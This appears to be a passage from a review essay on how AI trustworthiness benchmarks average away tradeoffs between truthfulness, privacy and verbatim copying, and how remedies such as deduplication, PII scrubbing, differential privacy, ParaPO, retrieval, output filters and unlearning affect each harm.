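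TrustGen, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues, scores each model out of 100 in each category and then averages the scores.

| Benchmark | False statements | Copying | Personal data | How it reports the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | Yes | Yes | No | Separate results |
| DecodingTrust | Only as part of robustness | No | Yes | One score per category |
| TrustLLM | Yes | No category | Yes | Separate categories |
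| TrustGen | Yes | No category | Yes | Category scores and an overall average |

None of the four benchmarks in the table covers all three harms. A developer could run DecodingTrust, TrustLLM and TrustGen without learning how often the model copies text. The table describes the benchmarks as first published, and their maintainers may have added tests since.

### What an average hides

TrustGen's results for models that accept both images and text show how an overall score can hide differences between models. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old, scored almost the same overall.

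| | Claude 3 Haiku | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 48.8 | 64.4 |
| Privacy | 82.3 | 44.5 |
| Average of all six categories | 69.5 | 68.4 |

A hospital that compared these models only by their average scores would see a difference of about one point. It would miss that one model scores almost 38 points higher on privacy and the other almost 16 points higher on truthfulness.

Across the ten models in this part of TrustGen, those with higher truthfulness scores tended to have lower privacy scores (a correlation of about −0.77). This may be because refusing to answer helps in a privacy test but not in most tests of factual knowledge. The pattern may not hold more widely, since there were only ten models and several came from the same developers.

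Results for newer models show the opposite. *Trustworthiness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, a 2024 survey since updated, tests models that answer from retrieved documents. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.0 for factuality and 62.0 for privacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 30.0 and 40.0. Their accountability scores were less than a point apart. Because factuality and privacy scores can rise together or move in opposite directions, a tester can't infer one from the other.

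Averages can also hide differences within a category. DecodingTrust's privacy score combines three tests, and higher scores mean less leakage.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses from training data | 83.8 | 77.3 |
| Personal data given earlier in the conversation | 52.0 | 72.9 |
| Understanding when something is private | 74.5 | 48.2 |
| Overall privacy score | 70.1 | 66.1 |

GPT-3.5 looks slightly better overall, but GPT-4 was much better at protecting data from earlier in the conversation. Without the third test, GPT-4 would lead by 75.1 to 67.9. A company whose assistant handles customers' details in its context would probably care most about the second row and could choose the wrong model if it relied on the total. The weights are also unclear, because Wang and colleagues say they gave the first test 0.4 and the others 0.3 each, but the published totals match a plain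 average.

Changes in rare harms are especially easy to miss in an average score. Suppose a model's leakage score is 100 minus the percentage of replies that leak, and its leak rate rises a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%. That adds 9,900 leaks per million replies, but the leakage score only falls from 99.99 to 99, and an average of three equally weighted scores falls by about a third of a point. A one-point gain in the factual accuracy score would more than offset that drop.

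Such a trade would also be unfair, because users would get slightly better answers while strangers who may never have used the model would have their phone numbers disclosed. Averaging the results lets the users' gain offset the strangers' harm. Requiring a minimum result for each harm would avoid this, although someone would still have to set the minimums.

Liang and colleagues chose not to reduce HELM to one number. They don't believe any single way of combining scores could suit every user's values and circumstances, though they accept that single numbers help with decisions. That seems right. A buyer can reasonably combine the scores with weights that fit a particular use, but only if the benchmark publishes them separately.

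Separate scores still leave out any harm that a benchmark doesn't test. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) describes DecodingTrust and TrustLLM as evaluating models at a single point in time. *HEAMS* (2026), which proposes a benchmark for AI systems with long-term memory, notes that both benchmarks test standalone models, not systems that keep information over time.

Separate tests matter most for leakage. *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a privacy leak that could come from the prompts a system receives, the model itself, or the surrounding software and tools. A benchmark that tests only the model would miss software faults such as the ChatGPT bug of March 2023.

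## What reduces each harm, and what does it do to the others?

To reduce these harms, developers can change the training data, the training method or the deployed product. Researchers usually test a remedy against only one harm, so they have measured few side effects, but some are large. For example, one method almost stopped a model from copying passages of books, but left it nearly unable to recite public-domain books and poems on request.

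### Removing duplicates

Models mainly memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so many developers delete extra copies before training. They usually find these copies by comparing whole documents. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that this misses passages repeated in otherwise different documents, such as quotations and copied code. It also treats the number of copies to keep as an open question.

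*Merlin* (2026) reports that deleting repeated strings cut verbatim copying about tenfold in an early experiment. Models retrained on deduplicated data were also at significantly lower risk from privacy attacks, according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026). Deduplication has less effect on paraphrasing, which fell by only about a third in Lee and colleagues' experiment with COVID-19 papers.

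Each near-duplicate contributes about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, according to a study that *Merlin* cites. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) found that documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act more like exact copies in training as models become more capable. Deduplication leaves one copy of everything, including secrets. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) warns against relying on deduplication alone to remove bank passwords or medical records.

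Deduplication might make false statements more common, though nobody seems to have measured this in a chat model. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* reports that repeating about 6% of the training examples halved hallucination in some cases. But the models were very simple, and removing exact copies from real training data can still leave a fact repeated in several differently worded documents.

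### Scrubbing personal data

Scrubbing software searches the training text for names, addresses and numbers, then deletes them or replaces them with placeholders. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-2 models fine-tuned on court cases, health records and emails. Scrubbing reduced leaks but didn't eliminate them. The paper's attacks extracted up to ten times as much personal data as earlier attacks, so older tests may have overstated how well defences worked.

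A scrubber that finds 99% of ten million phone numbers still leaves 100,000. Carlini and colleagues note that lists of forbidden patterns miss typos and unfamiliar formats. They also tried training two models on separate halves of the data and removing sentences that only one model predicted well. This missed some secrets, and it can't find a secret that appears in both halves. Scrubbers also have no pattern to look for when one person's messages discuss another person's divorce.

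Stricter scrubbing of personal data removes more useful text. If it deletes the names of journalists and scholars, the model can't learn whom to credit, which could make plagiarism worse. Deleting names could also cause factual errors about public figures. Both effects are plausible, but there seem to be no published measurements of either.

### Removing one person's data can expose another's

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted email addresses from the Enron collection, each occurring exactly once. They gave the model 25,000 prompts, noted which addresses it produced, removed those from the data and retrained it from the same starting point.

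The retrained model no longer produced the removed addresses, but it produced new ones. The researchers needed four rounds of removal before the same prompts produced no more addresses. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Because training can vary slightly from run to run, the researchers retrained five models on the unchanged data for comparison. In all five trials, the models trained after a removal produced more distinct addresses than those trained on the unchanged data.

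The newly exposed addresses were already close to being extracted from the original model, which assigned them higher probabilities than the addresses that never came out. They probably appeared once more likely addresses had been removed.

Adding some people's data to the training set can also expose other people's. The researchers trained ten models, each on more addresses than the last. The model trained on only the first tenth of the addresses revealed 5 of them, while the model trained on all the addresses revealed 39 from that same tenth. Similar names seem to be the main cause. After the researchers removed text with overlapping names from a later stage of training, only 10 of the 177 addresses that had first become extractable in that stage could still be extracted.

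These experiments cover only email addresses and fine-tuning, and phone numbers may behave differently because they don't contain names. Even so, a company that honours a deletion request by retraining should test whether the new model leaks anyone's data, not just the deleted data.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can affect the finished model. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one example. A training method A, which includes some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

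$$P[A(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

With ε = 2, any result is at most about 7.4 times as likely with the example as without it, apart from a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

In ordinary training, the program computes a gradient for each example, which is a list of changes to the weights that would make that example more probable. Private training uses the gradients g₁ to g_B of a batch of B examples as follows:

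$$\text{update direction} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \text{random noise}\right)$$

The clipping step shrinks any gradient longer than C to length C. If C is 10, a gradient of length 50 shrinks to a fifth of its size. The program then adds noise. If the noise is about as large as C, it hides the effect of any one example, but not a pattern shared by thousands of examples, because their gradients add up.

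In 2019, Carlini and colleagues tested this on a small language model trained on financial news, with one canary in the training data. The table shows four of their results. An exposure of about 1 means no sign of memorisation.

| Training | ε | Test loss | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No limit | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| Private | 1,000,000,000 | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| Private | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
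| Private | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |

Exposure fell from 31 to between about 1 and 3 in all the differentially private models that used the same optimiser. The researchers reported that the best private model's loss was 10% higher than the ordinary model's, though the figures in the table give about 8%. That private model had an ε of a billion, which provides no meaningful privacy guarantee. A little noise therefore protected this canary, but there is no proof that it would protect other secrets. Private training also took 10 to 100 times as long. Three standard methods of preventing overfitting had no significant effect on memorisation.

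Google's VaultGemma is the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start, according to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025). It has a billion weights and an ε of at most 2. Google tested it on about a million passages from its training data and found no memorised text, whereas every ordinary Gemma model had memorised some. But it scored only 11.2 on the TriviaQA quiz, compared with 39.8 for an ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size. Google says it is about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

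VaultGemma's guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not each person. If someone's phone number appears in six sequences, the limit for the six together rises to e¹², or about 163,000, which gives almost no protection. Lukas and colleagues found that even with a guarantee for each sentence, their fine-tuned models still leaked about 3% of personal data sequences.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) makes a different objection. Private training protects against someone who has the model's weights, but users of a chat product see only its replies, so this may be more protection than the developer needs. The objection doesn't apply to open models, whose weights anyone can download.

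Private training also increases false statements. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of claims that the real articles supported. On science topics, the privately trained VaultGemma scored 39.5% and the ordinary Gemma 3 scored 50.4%. These models also differ in other ways, so the researchers fine-tuned GPT-J on the same articles with and without private training. On AI topics that the model had never seen, it scored 37.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, 31.6% with private fine-tuning (ε = 8) and 32.9% with no fine-tuning, so the private model had apparently learned nothing useful about these topics.

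The private models often predicted the articles' text better than the ordinary model did, even though they wrote more false claims. The modest rise in test loss in the 2019 experiment is therefore a poor guide to how many false statements such a model would make. Private fine-tuning didn't significantly damage GPT-J's existing knowledge, which is more encouraging for a company that fine-tunes an existing model on customer records.

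### Training against copying

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, trained a model to prefer paraphrases over text it had memorised. They gave the model the openings of a million web documents and picked the 16,000 passages it continued most accurately. They had another model paraphrase each passage, then trained the first model further to raise the probability of each paraphrase relative to the original.

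The table shows results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, as percentages. For web and book passages, the researchers gave the model the start of a passage and counted the continuations that matched more than half of the real text. For creative writing, they measured the share of 11-word sequences that also occurred in a large collection of training text. For quotations, they asked for public-domain books and poems by title.

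| Version | Web passages copied | Book passages copied | Overlap in creative writing | Knowledge test | Quotations recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 64.0 | 26.5 |
| With ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 61.2 | 1.5 |
| After unlearning a set of books | 28.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 64.0 | 17.0 |
| With ordinary chat training | 19.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | Not comparable | 28.0 |

ParaPO reduced copying everywhere, but the model could hardly recite anything afterwards. If the model presents altered lines of a poem as the original, it has replaced copying with hallucination. A later version adds an instruction that either forbids or allows copying. In the chat-trained model, this version cut copied web passages from 19.9% to 7.6% when the instruction forbade copying, and kept recall of quotations at 27.5% when the instruction allowed it. The memorised text must therefore still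 be in the weights, and someone might find another way to extract it.

ParaPO may not reduce plagiarism much, since an uncredited paraphrase is still plagiarism. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't target copying that uses different words. They didn't measure leaks of personal data, and paraphrasing offers little protection against them, since a reworded sentence can contain the same phone number.

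Ordinary chat training reduced copying more than ParaPO did on all three measures and didn't harm recall of quotations. But low copying rates in a chat model can be misleading, as the 2023 extraction of training data from ChatGPT showed.

### Training to abstain

A developer can train a model to say "I don't know" by penalising wrong answers more than abstentions. The model may then also withhold correct answers, as Moon's small models did when they had the option to abstain. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a way to limit this problem. Models are trained to write out a check of their own answer, and false answers are left out of the text they learn to imitate. This reduced wrong answers while largely preserving the number of questions the models answered.

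No one seems to have measured how abstention affects leaks, but abstention alone probably won't prevent them. A model abstains when it lacks the answer, but it can reproduce a phone number it has memorised. If DeepMind's chatbot had learned to withhold only the phone numbers it was inventing, a stranger could have relied on every number it still gave out. Developers therefore also have to train models to refuse requests for private information even when the models could answer correctly.

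Similarly, abstention training gives a model no reason to avoid an accurate paragraph that someone else wrote.

### Retrieval with citations

Retrieval gives the model documents to answer from, so the model depends less on what it memorised, and citations let users check the answer. Retrieval seems to reduce false statements. GPT-5.2 Thinking's reported error rate was about half as high with web search as without it, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

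A citation can still point to a real document that doesn't support the claim, and serious sourcing problems were common in the European Broadcasting Union's audit of news answers. Someone has to compare the claim with the cited passage as well as check that the link works. The source itself may also be wrong.

Khaderi and colleagues measured how retrieval affects leaks of memorised data. They held ten-turn conversations with three base models trained on the Enron emails, and retrieved Wikipedia passages that contained none of the contact details they were looking for. Retrieval reduced the number of leaked details by 74% to 83% when the system discarded earlier messages after each turn, but only by 26% to 38% when it kept them. Keeping only one earlier turn led to about as many leaks as keeping the full conversation.

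Random passages of the same length as the retrieved ones produced most of the reduction in leakage when the system discarded earlier messages, and about half or more of it when the system kept them. Extra text, relevant or not, seems to make the model less likely to reproduce what it memorised. An earlier study found that retrieval cut the number of extracted email addresses from 245 to 2, but it tested only single questions. A developer who relied on such a test would overestimate the protection in a real conversation.

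Retrieval can also create leaks by finding a home address on the web, as Grok did. It could reduce plagiarism by letting the system name its sources, or increase it by giving the system their text to copy. There seems to be no good measurement of its overall effect on plagiarism.

### Filters on the output

A filter for copied text compares each reply with an index of known works and blocks long matches. It catches exact copies but misses paraphrases, and it can miss copies with a few words changed. Satvaty and colleagues cite a study in which counting near-copies as well as exact ones doubled the measured amount of memorisation, so a filter for exact matches could miss about half of the memorised text.

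The filter can also block properly credited quotations and standard licence notices. If it makes the model choose another word instead of stopping the reply, it can turn a correct quotation into a false one. How often this happens in deployed products is unknown.

A format filter blocks anything that looks like a phone number, card number or social security number, but it can't distinguish real numbers from invented ones. With DeepMind's chatbot, a filter would have blocked 825 social security numbers, only one of which may have been real, and the phone numbers of about 200 helplines.

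This filter blocks invented numbers, so it reduces hallucination as well as personal data leakage. But it misses digits written out as words, home addresses and diagnoses. It also can't stop the indirect leaks that Fairoze and colleagues found, in which ordinary replies revealed a secret number without containing it.

### Unlearning

Developers use unlearning to try to remove specific text from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In the simplest version, they reverse the usual training step for that text, so the model becomes less likely to produce it.

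In the ParaPO table, unlearning a set of books reduced copying from those books to zero, but copying of web passages fell only from 33.4% to 28.3%, and overlap in creative writing hardly changed. It also reduced recall of quotations from 26.5% to 17.0%, even though the quotations came from books and poems in the public domain.

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, inserted new passages into the training data of Pythia models and then tried to remove them. Unlearning often failed to remove the text and made the models worse. The researchers replaced parts of the models' internal activity and found that only some words of a memorised passage depended directly on the prompt that triggered it. The models produced the rest through their ordinary ability to continue text, so there was no separate store of the passage to delete.

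Retraining without the data is more reliable than unlearning, but it is expensive and can expose other people's data, as Borkar and colleagues showed. Unlearning could also replace a leak with a hallucination. A model that has forgotten a woman's date of birth but can still write biographies may invent another date. No one seems to have measured how often this happens.

### Does less copying mean more false statements?

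Models can copy less and still retain many facts. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that models very often learn facts from documents without memorising their wording. In the ParaPO experiments, unlearning books left Llama's knowledge score unchanged at 64.0. Ordinary chat training reduced copying while a combined score for knowledge and reasoning rose from 61.8 to 73.9, but it also taught the model other skills, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of copying less. ParaPO itself lowered the knowledge score by 2.8 points for Llama and 1.1 for Qwen2.5 7B. These scores come from tests with set answers and don't count false statements in ordinary replies.

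The evidence for this trade-off is much stronger for rare facts. A model can restate the causes of a war in new words, but it has to reproduce a birthday or a phone number exactly. Private training can't separate the birthday a user needs from the phone number a stranger shouldn't have, because both may appear in only a few examples.

Ramesh and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, for 15 passes through the data. With ordinary training, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With an ε of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to learn it. With an ε of 13 or less, the model didn't learn even the facts that appeared 60 times. The models they fine-tuned privately also spread probability over more possible next tokens, which makes wrong names and dates more likely. The researchers suggest this as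 a possible mechanism but haven't proven it.

Huang, Yang and Potts argue that verbatim memorisation is so closely tied to a model's general abilities that removing it without damaging the model will be very difficult, especially in the best models. Their experiments support this for the unlearning methods they tested, on models with up to 6.9 billion weights, but the claim about the best models is an extrapolation.

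On the other hand, less copying could in principle make answers more accurate. Wang and colleagues analyse the limits on a model's memory, and memory that holds a novel word for word can't hold other facts. Nobody seems to have shown this gain in accuracy in a large model.

A model that has forgotten a fact could abstain or look it up instead of inventing a replacement. Ramesh and colleagues didn't test either option. They think training models to express uncertainty could reduce the trade-off, but don't expect it to eliminate hallucination.
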